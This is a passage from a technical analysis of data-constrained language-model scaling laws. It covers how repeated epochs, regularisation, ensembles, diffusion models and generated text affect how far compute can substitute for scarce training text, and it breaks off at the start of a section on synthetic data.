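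A model may also be too large for its text, even in a single pass. In the Chinchilla law, a larger model always has a lower loss. Bryant and Liu add an overfitting penalty, cN^γ/D^δ, where N is model size, D is the number of unique tokens, and c, γ and δ are fitted constants. The penalty grows with model size and applies from the first pass, so each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which loss rises. Bryant and Liu suggest that a very large model may memorise individual examples on first reading instead of learning general patterns.

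Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, use a penalty that is zero for a single pass, so the Chinchilla law is unchanged in that case. This isn't evidence against single-pass overfitting, because they first fitted the Chinchilla law to their single-pass runs and then designed the penalty to explain the extra loss in runs that repeated text.

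Bryant and Liu's own fits give mixed evidence on whether the penalty grows with model size. On the Chinchilla runs, γ is 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.5, so those runs provide almost no evidence either way. On Farseer, a set of 400 single-pass results for models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, γ is 0.195, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.22.

The Farseer constants would make text much harder to replace. A compute-optimal model would have about 0.8 billion parameters and train on about 19 billion tokens. To match its loss, a developer would need at least 6 billion tokens, about a third of the original text, and with that little text the model would need about 14 billion parameters. With less text, no model of any size would reach that loss. This too is an extrapolation, since 14 billion parameters is more than twice the size of the largest model in the set.

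## How much does repeating the data help?

Training on the same text two to four times is almost as good as training on new text, so a developer can do without half the text by using a little more compute. Later passes help less and less, and in some experiments they make the model worse. Under the best-known law for repeated data, a developer with unlimited compute can match a compute-optimal model with about a tenth of the text that model used. Experiments from 2026 contradict that law on how to use the compute and on what happens near the limit, but they imply that doing without most of the text takes a similar amount of extra compute.

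### Discounting repeated tokens

Before 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much additional epochs help. The models had up to 9 billion parameters and processed up to 900 billion tokens, and some trained for as many as 1,500 epochs.

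"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) describes a set of runs that fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens but varied how many of the tokens were new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass through 178 billion. In a similar test with 4.2 billion parameters, scores on 19 language tasks didn't differ significantly up to about four passes.

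The 0.5% gap slightly understates the harm, because most of a model's loss is unavoidable. With the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used, the reducible loss of the larger model is about 0.32 out of 2.19, so the gap is 3.4% of the part that training can affect. Closing it would take about 20% more compute, even if the amount of text could grow too.

To describe the whole range, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data, D′. If R is the number of epochs after the first,

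D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)), with R\* = 15.4

Each additional epoch, or pass through the data, is worth about 6% less than the one before. Training for 4 epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. This multiple rises to 10.6 at 16 epochs and 15.2 at 40, and it never exceeds 16.4.

They discounted parameters in the same way. Let N_U be the compute-optimal model size for a single pass over the text, about one parameter for every 20 tokens, and let S be the excess, N/N_U − 1. The effective number of parameters is

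N′ = N_U + N_U · S\* · (1 − e^(−S/S\*)), with S\* = 5.3

A model ten times the size suited to its text counts as 5.3 times that size, and the limit is 6.3 times. The complete law is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1,488/D′^0.353

### The largest possible saving

Since D′ and N′ both have upper limits, repetition lowers the minimum loss for a given text without removing it. The largest saving follows from the two limits:

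1. As in the single-pass example, call the two penalties at the compute-optimal start 1 each, so the reducible loss is 2.
2. With unlimited compute and the same text, the parameter penalty falls to 6.3^(−0.353) = 0.52 and the data penalty to 16.4^(−0.353) = 0.37. The reducible loss is then 0.89, which is 55% lower.
3. A compute-optimal single pass would need (2/0.89)^(1/0.353), or about 9.8 times, as much text to reach the same loss.

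So the law allows roughly a tenfold saving from a compute-optimal start, but getting close to it takes a lot of compute. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss from models with 20 to 60 times the usual parameters and epochs. This took about 7,000 times the compute of the single-pass optimum, and the loss rose beyond that point.

### What the law implies for σ

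The next table shows how to match the loss of a compute-optimal single pass with less text, using the least compute possible under this law. The last column gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and unique tokens when the developer chooses both the model size and the number of epochs.

| Text, as a share of the start | Epochs | Model size | Compute needed | σ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
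| 100% | 1 | 1× | 1× | 0 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.94× | 1.07× | 0.40 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 0.96× | 1.4× | 0.49 |
| 15% | 14 | 1.1× | 2.4× | 0.50 |
| 12% | 26 | 1.4× | 4.3× | 0.48 |
| 10.5% | 53 | 2.2× | 12× | 0.38 |
| 10.2% | no number is enough | – | no amount is enough | 0 (limit) |

In a single pass under the Chinchilla law, replacing half the text took 25% more compute, and replacing three quarters took about four times as much compute. With repetition, the same replacements take 7% and 40% more compute. The developer also no longer needs an enormous model. As long as at least 15% of the text remains, the best model is about the same size as the original but is trained on the text more times.

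σ is 0 at both ends of the range. Text is hard to replace at the far end, where the value of further epochs and parameters fades exponentially and compute and text approach fixed proportions. The σ of 0 at the start doesn't mean that text is hard to replace, just as it didn't in the single-pass case. Over most of the range, σ is between 0.4 and 0.5, so compute and text are complements even where replacing text takes little extra compute.

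### When repetition makes the model worse

The effective-data law cannot describe a model that gets worse with more training, because D′ never falls as epochs are added. Muennighoff and colleagues saw models get worse in some of their runs, but left most of those runs out when fitting the law, reasoning that better regularisation (methods that discourage a model from memorising its training text) would have prevented the problem.

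Lovelace and colleagues instead built the damage into their law. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. Their law counts every repeated token in full but adds an overfitting penalty to the loss:

penalty = P · R · N/U

P is a fitted constant, 0.023 with standard settings. The penalty grows with each extra epoch and with the number of parameters per unique token. This form explains 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law. A version with four constants explains over 99%, and its penalty grows as R to the power 1.7, so each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the last.

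They then tested the laws on three combinations of text and compute, training the model that each law predicted would be best for each combination. The table gives each model's number of parameters, epochs and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Law of Muennighoff and colleagues | Law of Lovelace and colleagues |
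|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The larger models trained for fewer epochs did better each time. The last two rows use the same text, but the final row uses twice as much compute. The extra compute made the first two plans worse and lowered perplexity only for the third. Even for that plan, the average result on 19 downstream tasks got slightly worse, rising from 1.30 to 1.34 bits per byte.

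Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to add epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference to the constants in the older law. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken A, B, E and the exponents from DeepMind's runs instead of their own, and with those constants the law explains only 71% of the variation among their single-epoch runs. Refitting the constants raises this to 99%. It also raises S\* from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that excess parameters hardly lose value.

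The limit on replacing text depends largely on that one constant. If excess parameters kept their full value and nothing else in the law changed, the largest saving would be about 117-fold instead of tenfold, and σ would approach 0.74 instead of 0 as compute became abundant. A refit changes the other constants too, so the 117-fold figure is not an estimate, but it shows how unreliable the tenfold figure is.

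### Weight decay and the price of replacement

Weight decay is a common form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times the standard strength, which cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. The stronger setting gave better results with repeated text and enough compute, but worse results in a single epoch at every level of compute.

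Models trained on 250 million unique tokens with standard weight decay reached a perplexity of 23.38 with 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, 22.91 with 5 × 10¹⁸ and 23.13 with 10¹⁹. The last increase in compute made perplexity worse, so it did not substitute for more text. With strong weight decay, the same three budgets gave 22.93, 21.66 and 20.34. Changing one training setting therefore changed both the point at which extra compute stops helping and the value of σ.

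These results also show how much compute it takes to replace text, without relying on any law for repetition. Lovelace and colleagues fitted a single-pass law that predicts how much fresh text and compute would give the same perplexity in one compute-optimal pass.

| Unique tokens used | Model and setting | Perplexity | Fresh tokens for the same result | Saving in text | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
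| 250 million | 700M, 5 epochs, standard | 22.90 | 1.9 billion | 7.7-fold | 2.8× |
| 250 million | 1B, 6 epochs, strong | 20.34 | 2.4 billion | 9.7-fold | 3.3× |
| 500 million | 2.2B, 3 epochs, standard | 17.73 | 3.2 billion | 6.5-fold | 3.2× |
| 500 million | 2.5B, 4 epochs, strong | 16.63 | 3.8 billion | 7.5-fold | 3.4× |

Under the law of Muennighoff and colleagues, the 7.7-fold reduction in the first row, which removes roughly 85% of the text, takes about 3.3 times the compute, close to the 2.8 times here. The best plan differs between the two studies, since under the older law the model would stay near its original size and the text would be repeated far more often. Under the single-pass Chinchilla law, a reduction that large would be close to impossible.

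The overfitting penalty is zero for a single pass, so the law predicts that, with unlimited compute, training an enormous model for one pass gives the lowest loss. For 250 million tokens and standard weight decay, it predicts that an infinitely large model would reach a perplexity of 22.6, barely better than the 22.9 that a 700-million-parameter model reached in five epochs. Under this law, repetition greatly reduces the compute needed to reach low losses but hardly changes the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of text.

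### Measuring what a repeat is worth

In both laws, the value of a repeated token comes from a formula fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this value more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, for 1 to 16 epochs, on a total of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. For each size they also trained models for one epoch on different amounts of text, which gave them a curve of loss against the amount of fresh data.

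They could then look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. For example, if three epochs on 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on 2.6 billion, the 2 billion repeated tokens reduce the loss as much as 1.6 billion fresh ones would. Each repeated token is then worth 0.8 of a fresh token on average.

The tokens of a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh ones at every level of training. After eight epochs, the average value of the repeats was about 0.65 with 300 training tokens per parameter, and zero or less with 5. The number of epochs at which repeats were on average worth half a fresh token was roughly

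2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all the tokens processed. That is four to five epochs for runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for runs with 300.

Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than the single pass. No effective-data law can reproduce this, whatever its constants, because the effective data D′ is never less than the unique data U. They also found that repeated runs had a higher loss than runs that used the same compute on fresh text, and that the extra loss was nearly proportional to R · N/U, the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues had used in their penalty.

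With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss on the fitted surface is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. At that point, each repeated token is worth about half a fresh one, so the model benefits as much as it would from about three epochs' worth of fresh text. By the fitted exponents, a compute-optimal single pass would need four to five times as much text to reach the same loss. Using more compute than this raises the loss, at least within the range of sizes tested. This limit is lower than the others, probably in part because these models had no weight decay or other regularisation.

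### Larger models tolerate fewer epochs on the same text

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether repetition harms large models more. Chai and Xiong found that it depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. When they gave every model the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Both results follow from R · N/U, since N/U, the number of parameters per unique token, rises with model size in the first case and stays constant in the second.

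Forecasters are interested in the first case. As long as compute grows much faster than text, models will keep getting larger relative to their text, and the number of useful epochs will fall. Repeated text is almost as good as new text for the first few epochs, but in that case a developer who has already used this gain cannot get it again the next year by adding compute.

How often a developer can repeat data depends on the type of text and the spacing of the repeats, as well as the number of unique tokens. Chai and Xiong found that computer code can be repeated fewer times than prose. After 16 epochs, the loss of a small model trained on code was well above its minimum, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen. Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row gave much worse results than going through the whole text once per epoch.

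Repetition does less harm when the rest of the training text is new. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of valuable text, such as German or mathematics, with a practically unlimited supply of general web text. In more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of repeats of the scarce text reached 15 to 20. When they relaxed a quality filter, training on a larger set of slightly worse documents worked better than repeating the top 1% many times. A developer short of one kind of text can therefore partly replace it with other text. If all kinds are short, the limits for repeating the whole training set apply.

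### Putting a price on text

Bryant and Liu treat the amount of text as a choice. Their law, whose overfitting term appeared in the single-pass case, is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

Here T is the number of tokens processed, D is the number of unique tokens, and L₀ is the loss of an untrained model that guesses every token with equal probability. The loss stays between E and L₀. Repeated tokens count in full towards T, so more epochs can remove the b/T^β penalty completely, but they cannot reduce the overfitting term. Each amount of unique text therefore has a best model size, even with unlimited training.

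They fitted this law to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, including those with the most repetition. For 800 million unique tokens, the fitted law gives a best model size of about 600 million parameters. With unlimited training on those tokens, a model of that size would match a compute-optimal model trained for a single pass on about eight times as much text, which is close to the tenfold limit of the effective-data law.

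The fit is less convincing for large models. In the comparison at 8.7 billion parameters, the constants predict that training for four epochs on a quarter of the text raises the loss by about 2.6%, but the measured increase was 0.5%.

Bryant and Liu also give an example in which a developer with a fixed budget buys both text and compute. They chose the constants of the overfitting term for illustration, so only the pattern matters. When text is as cheap as web pages, the developer spends 12% of the budget on text and trains for 2.7 epochs. When a token costs 100 times as much relative to compute, as licensed text might, the developer spends 63% of the budget on text and trains for 80 epochs. At 1,000 times the original relative price, the developer spends 86% on text and trains for 1,250 epochs.

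A cost-minimising firm's response to prices reveals σ. In this example, a 100-fold rise in the relative price of text raises the ratio of compute to text only eightfold, which implies a σ of about 0.45. This estimate is approximate because the loss also changes between the cases. If σ were above 1, the share of the budget spent on text would fall as text became more expensive.

### Why the laws disagree

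Much of the disagreement is about which runs to include. Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs in which too much training or too large a model had raised the loss. Lovelace and colleagues kept far more of these runs when they tested their own law on the same data, and Chai and Xiong deliberately measured the increase in loss. Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss reached at any point in a run instead of the loss at the end, so in their data extra training can never raise the loss.

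The last approach is closest to what a forecaster needs for the elasticity between compute and unique tokens, because a developer can always stop early, choose a smaller model or leave compute unused. A rising loss in an experiment therefore shows that compute has stopped helping under that training method, but not that having more compute would make a developer worse off.

Differences in the strength of regularisation explain another part of the variation between the studies, and each law's constants apply only to the training methods used in the runs it was fitted to. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fits another law to runs that combine weight decay with hiding part of the input. Ensembles and other ways of learning more from a fixed amount of text could further raise the limit on how much repetition helps.

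The mathematical forms also imply different values of σ where there are few experimental results. An exponential discount makes σ fall to 0 when compute is abundant, while a power-law penalty for small models, with no limit on useful size, keeps it well above 0. Both can fit reasonably well within the tested range, so the experiments give a much better estimate of the compute needed to replace half or three quarters of the text than of the compute needed to replace the last few percent.

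### From these experiments to frontier models

The 8.7-billion-parameter runs by Muennighoff and colleagues each took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, about a sixtieth of the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The 2026 studies used much smaller runs. The largest test by Lovelace and colleagues took 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 20,000 times less than Chinchilla. Frontier training compute has kept growing since Chinchilla.

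Extrapolating from small models to large ones gives very different answers even within one study. Consider a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, that reads 350 billion tokens four times. With standard weight decay, the one-constant penalty of Lovelace and colleagues adds 0.014 to the loss, while their four-constant penalty, which fits the small models better, adds 0.11. The larger figure is about 70% of the reducible loss that their single-pass law predicts for a model of that size trained on fresh text. With strong weight decay, the four-constant penalty adds less than 0.001. Repeating data for a few epochs could therefore raise the loss of frontier models substantially or hardly at all, and finding out which will require training runs with much larger models.

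## How far can better training methods stretch a fixed dataset?

With the best training methods tested so far, a developer with abundant compute needs about a quarter as much text as with standard methods, and perhaps a fifth with unlimited compute. These figures come from models trained on 200 million tokens, while Chinchilla was trained on about 7,000 times as many. Such methods reduce the text needed to reach a given loss, but the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and unique tokens stays well below 1. If text is nearly fixed and compute keeps growing, progress therefore depends on methods becoming more data-efficient every year.

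### Data-augmenting and compute-augmenting progress

A developer who trains a larger model on less text, or repeats the text more often, moves along an isoquant. The methods stay the same, and compute takes the place of text. A better method moves the isoquant itself, so that the same loss requires less of at least one input. Economists describe such a shift by multiplying each input by an efficiency factor. In the Chinchilla law, this gives

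L = E + A/(a_N · N)^α + B/(a_D · D)^β

Both factors, a_D and a_N, start at 1. Data-augmenting progress raises a_D. With a_D = 2, training on 1 trillion tokens gives the same data penalty as training on 2 trillion at a_D = 1. Compute-augmenting progress raises a_N, which lets a smaller model match a larger one, reducing the compute needed to train on a given text.

At the compute-optimal split, a 1% rise in either a_N or a_D lowers the loss by the same amount. This no longer holds when text runs short, because a single pass over the text leaves a data penalty of B/(a_D · U)^β however large a_N · N becomes. Only more text or a higher a_D can lower that penalty.

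The same thing happens in any CES function with σ below 1. Output's growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two effective inputs. The weight on the faster-growing input shrinks towards zero, so in the long run output grows only as fast as the slower-growing one. The table gives an example with σ = 0.5, equal starting weights and output starting at 1, where compute grows fivefold a year and text grows 3% a year.

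| Yearly improvement in methods | Output after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.25 | 3% |
| 50%, compute-augmenting | 1.81 | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3% |
| 50%, data-augmenting | 2.36 | 4.36 | 11.3 | 55% |

After four years, the gains in compute efficiency have barely increased output, while equally large gains in data efficiency have multiplied it by five. If σ were above 1, the faster-growing input would instead determine how fast output grows.

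### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues looked for training methods that get more out of a fixed dataset when compute is unlimited. Their baseline tunes the learning rate, model size and number of epochs but keeps weight decay at the usual 0.1. Its best loss on 200 million tokens of web text is 3.75. Under this baseline, a model with 1.4 billion parameters does worse than one with 600 million, so extra compute soon stops helping.

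They improved on this baseline in two ways:

- **Stronger weight decay.** They tuned weight decay together with the other settings for each model size. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, more than 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell with every increase in size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43.
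- **Ensembling.** They trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than 3.43. With many members, the ensemble did best when each model trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would suit it alone.

Continuing to increase both the size and number of models would give an estimated loss of 3.17. Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as how much more data the baseline would need to reach the same losses.

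| Method | Data multiple for the best model trained | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, strong weight decay | 2.09× | 2.29× |
| Ensemble, with both changes | 3.75× | 5.17× |

The baseline's loss falls slowly as text is added, so the baseline would need much more text to lower its loss from 3.75 to 3.17. The limits depend on several layers of curve fitting, so the figures for models that Kim and colleagues actually trained are more reliable.

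The best ensemble used five models of 1.4 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training one such model for eight epochs takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Kim and colleagues doubled the epochs for ensemble members, so the ensemble took ten times as much compute as the single model. It reduced the text needed by a factor of 1.8. They weren't trying to save compute, and a combination that used less might do as well.

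An ensemble also takes more compute to run, but distillation can remove most of that compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a single new model of that size on the generated and original text together. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over that best single model.

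Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that probably overstates the saving because the run on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings. Retuning that run might have improved its score, since smaller batches, which update the parameters more often, raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

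### Hiding part of the text

Another way to use more compute on a fixed text is to train on altered copies of it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tests masked-input regularisation, in which the model learns to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens randomly hidden. Hiding tokens discourages the model from relying on accidental details that identify a particular passage. Each training step requires a second run through the model, which roughly doubles the compute.

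With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. It lowered the loss of a 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006. The study estimates that, with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, masking helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text.

That estimate compares the predicted losses of infinitely large models. On the study's curve for such models, the 0.03 improvement measured at 100 million tokens matches the gain from only about 8% more text, so much of the 1.3-fold gain may come from extrapolation. Masking's largest improvement on a downstream test was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. This is also less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 50%.

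### Diffusion models and repeated text

Most language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It generates text by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same sentence gives the model a different prediction task each time.

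In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. The autoregressive models did better at first, but the diffusion models overtook them with enough compute. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their best result after 50 epochs and the diffusion models after 500.

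They also fitted the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. R\* was about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for autoregressive ones. Under that law, 100 epochs are worth 91 epochs of fresh text to a diffusion model but only 16 to an autoregressive one. However, earlier studies had found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss in a single pass over the data.

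Both types of model in this comparison used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which is far too weak for autoregressive models trained for many epochs. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's data efficiency to randomly hiding tokens. It also finds that autoregressive models with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training) can match or beat diffusion models.

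*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison with both levels of weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the second row does not show that diffusion is worse. Diffusion and autoregressive models also had similar losses at 140 and 664 million parameters when both used strong weight decay. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage therefore came from the weak regularisation of the autoregressive models.

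Random masking still seems useful, since it gave autoregressive models a small further gain. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which alterations borrowed from diffusion training help autoregressive models on a fixed dataset, while keeping their architecture and left-to-right generation unchanged.

### Do better methods raise σ?

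A method can save text without making compute a better substitute for it. Kim and colleagues compared their three recipes on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated how the lowest achievable loss falls as text is added. The estimated exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the estimated losses with unlimited text were between 1.89 and 1.96. If the true values are the same for every recipe, the recipes differ only in the constant B, and the better ones save the same percentage of text at every scale. This is equivalent to a higher a_D, which leaves σ unchanged at any ratio of effective inputs. The evidence covers only an eightfold range of text, so the saving could shrink or grow at the scale of frontier models.

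A new method can still raise the measured σ if more compute had stopped helping under the old one. With the standard recipe, σ was 0 once larger models stopped lowering the loss, but strong weight decay let larger models keep lowering it.

The rise in σ depends on how the loss approaches its limit. If the remaining gap shrinks as 1/N^α and the number of epochs stays fixed, σ approaches 1/(1 + α) as compute becomes abundant. Kim and colleagues' exponent of 1.02 gives a σ of about 0.50. Adding members to an ensemble shrinks the gap at about the same rate, so σ is again about 0.50.

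Better regularisation raises σ from 0 to about 0.5 in the range where the standard recipe fails, which is still below the 0.74 that the single-pass Chinchilla law gives when compute is abundant. With the new recipe, each doubling of model size halves the remaining gap, so the first few doublings capture most of the possible gain.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proposes a formula, SoftQ, in which a separate constant largely determines σ. Writing s for that constant, the formula is

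L = E + [A/N^s + B/U^(s/(1+α))]^(α/s)

The outer exponent changes only the scale on which output is measured, so it doesn't affect the elasticity of substitution (σ) between parameters and unique tokens. When the number of epochs is chosen freely, σ therefore lies between 1/(1 + s) and 1/(1 + s/(1 + α)). The study's curve for infinitely large models implies that α is 0.14. If s = 1, this puts σ between 0.50 and 0.53.

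The study fitted several laws to 20 combinations of model size and text. The typical error was 0.027 for the additive Chinchilla form, 0.013 with s fixed at 1 and 0.008 with s fitted to the data. A σ near 0.5 is thus a rough guide. The additive form fits badly because it implies that extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models, whereas larger models gained more in the experiments.

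These distinctions matter when a forecaster estimates σ from the history of AI instead of from controlled experiments. Suppose developers now use ten times as much compute and half as much text to reach a given loss as they did a few years ago. They may have used known methods to replace text with compute, or better methods may have halved the text needed while the extra compute contributed little. Training models with the old methods and the new amount of compute would help separate these explanations.

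A single gain in data efficiency also offsets growing demand for text for only a limited time. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the amount of text they need grows about 2.2-fold a year. A 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency would offset about two years of that growth. After that, a_D would have to keep rising about 2.2-fold a year, because the supply of text grows by only a few percent annually.

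### How much past progress came from better use of data?

If past methods raised a_D this quickly, a shortage of text might not slow progress much. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress has been data-augmenting. Cunningham and colleagues infer from this that data will not become a bottleneck.

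That conclusion requires a_D to keep growing fast enough, and past growth doesn't guarantee that it will. a_D is also hard to distinguish from a_N in historical data, because the two have the same effect on the loss near the compute-optimal split. They are easier to distinguish in models trained on unusually large or small amounts of text per parameter.

Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This gain could reflect better use of parameters, better use of text or better text, so measures of overall efficiency like this one don't show how far better training methods can stretch a fixed dataset.

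Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the contribution of better text directly. They trained models on different combinations of publicly documented training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text collections improved compute efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent.

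A compute-optimal run at this budget would use about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in the 2019 collection, so text wasn't scarce in the usual sense. The experiment mainly measured how useful each token was. The 12-fold gain therefore doesn't mean that developers now need only a twelfth as much text.

Much of the improvement in text collections came from better filtering, which raises quality but reduces quantity. Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of a collection and each remaining token is worth three average ones. A developer with only enough compute to train on a tenth of the collection gets three times as much effective text, but one who could have trained on all of it loses 70%. The filter therefore helps when compute is scarce but hurts when text is scarce, unless repeating the filtered text makes up the difference.

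Patel and Han also warn that their results may not hold for larger models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They point out that heavy filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. A reader commenting on an Epoch AI newsletter article about software progress argued that such gains have diminishing returns and that forecasts should allow for this. The reader thought developers had passed the point of severely diminishing returns from public text years ago, but gave no measurements.

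### The acceleration in pretraining loss in 2026

A shortage of text had not stopped improvements in pretraining by late 2026, according to OpenAI's figures. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before further training for chat or other tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not trained on.

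In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times faster. In response, Kaplan (2026) published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that shows Anthropic's pretraining loss also falling over time.

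Loss could fall faster because developers found ways to train on less text or because they used more compute. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of research at once in a model from around March 2026, and increased compute in the models that followed. If so, the sharp change reflects when the improvements were applied, and the average rate of improvement over the whole period may be a better guide to the future.

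Without an estimate of E, the irreducible loss, for OpenAI's code, the size of the drop doesn't show whether better methods or better data were needed either. With the Chinchilla law's exponents at 0.35 and plenty of text, the compute needed to lower the loss by 0.156 depends on how much reducible loss there was to begin with. If it was 1.0, 2.6 times the compute would be enough, which is less than a typical year's growth in frontier training compute. If it was 0.5, the same drop would take 8.5 times the compute, which is more than a typical year's growth.

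The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens contain more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the slow progress before 2026 may be partly an artefact. The change came too early to explain the rapid fall since February 2026.

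Results on code may not carry over to other text, either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training mix. A model trained on more code could improve on OpenAI's sample without improving as much on ordinary prose. Code is also one of the easier kinds of text to produce by machine, because developers can check it by running it.

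Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Estimating σ would also require each model's number of unique tokens and epochs, and test runs that vary text and compute separately while keeping the training methods fixed.

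## Can compute be turned into data?

Developers can use compute to generate new training text as well as to train on existing text. If a generated token is always worth the same fraction of a human-written one, compute can replace human text entirely, and the extra compute required delays progress without slowing it in the long run. If the total benefit of generated text levels off at the equivalent of some multiple of the human text, the supply of human text still limits progress. In most experiments with rephrased text, the benefit levels off.

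### Generated text in the production function

Let G be the number of generated tokens and q the worth of one in human tokens. If q is 0.5, two generated tokens lower the loss as much as one new human token. The Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + qG)^β

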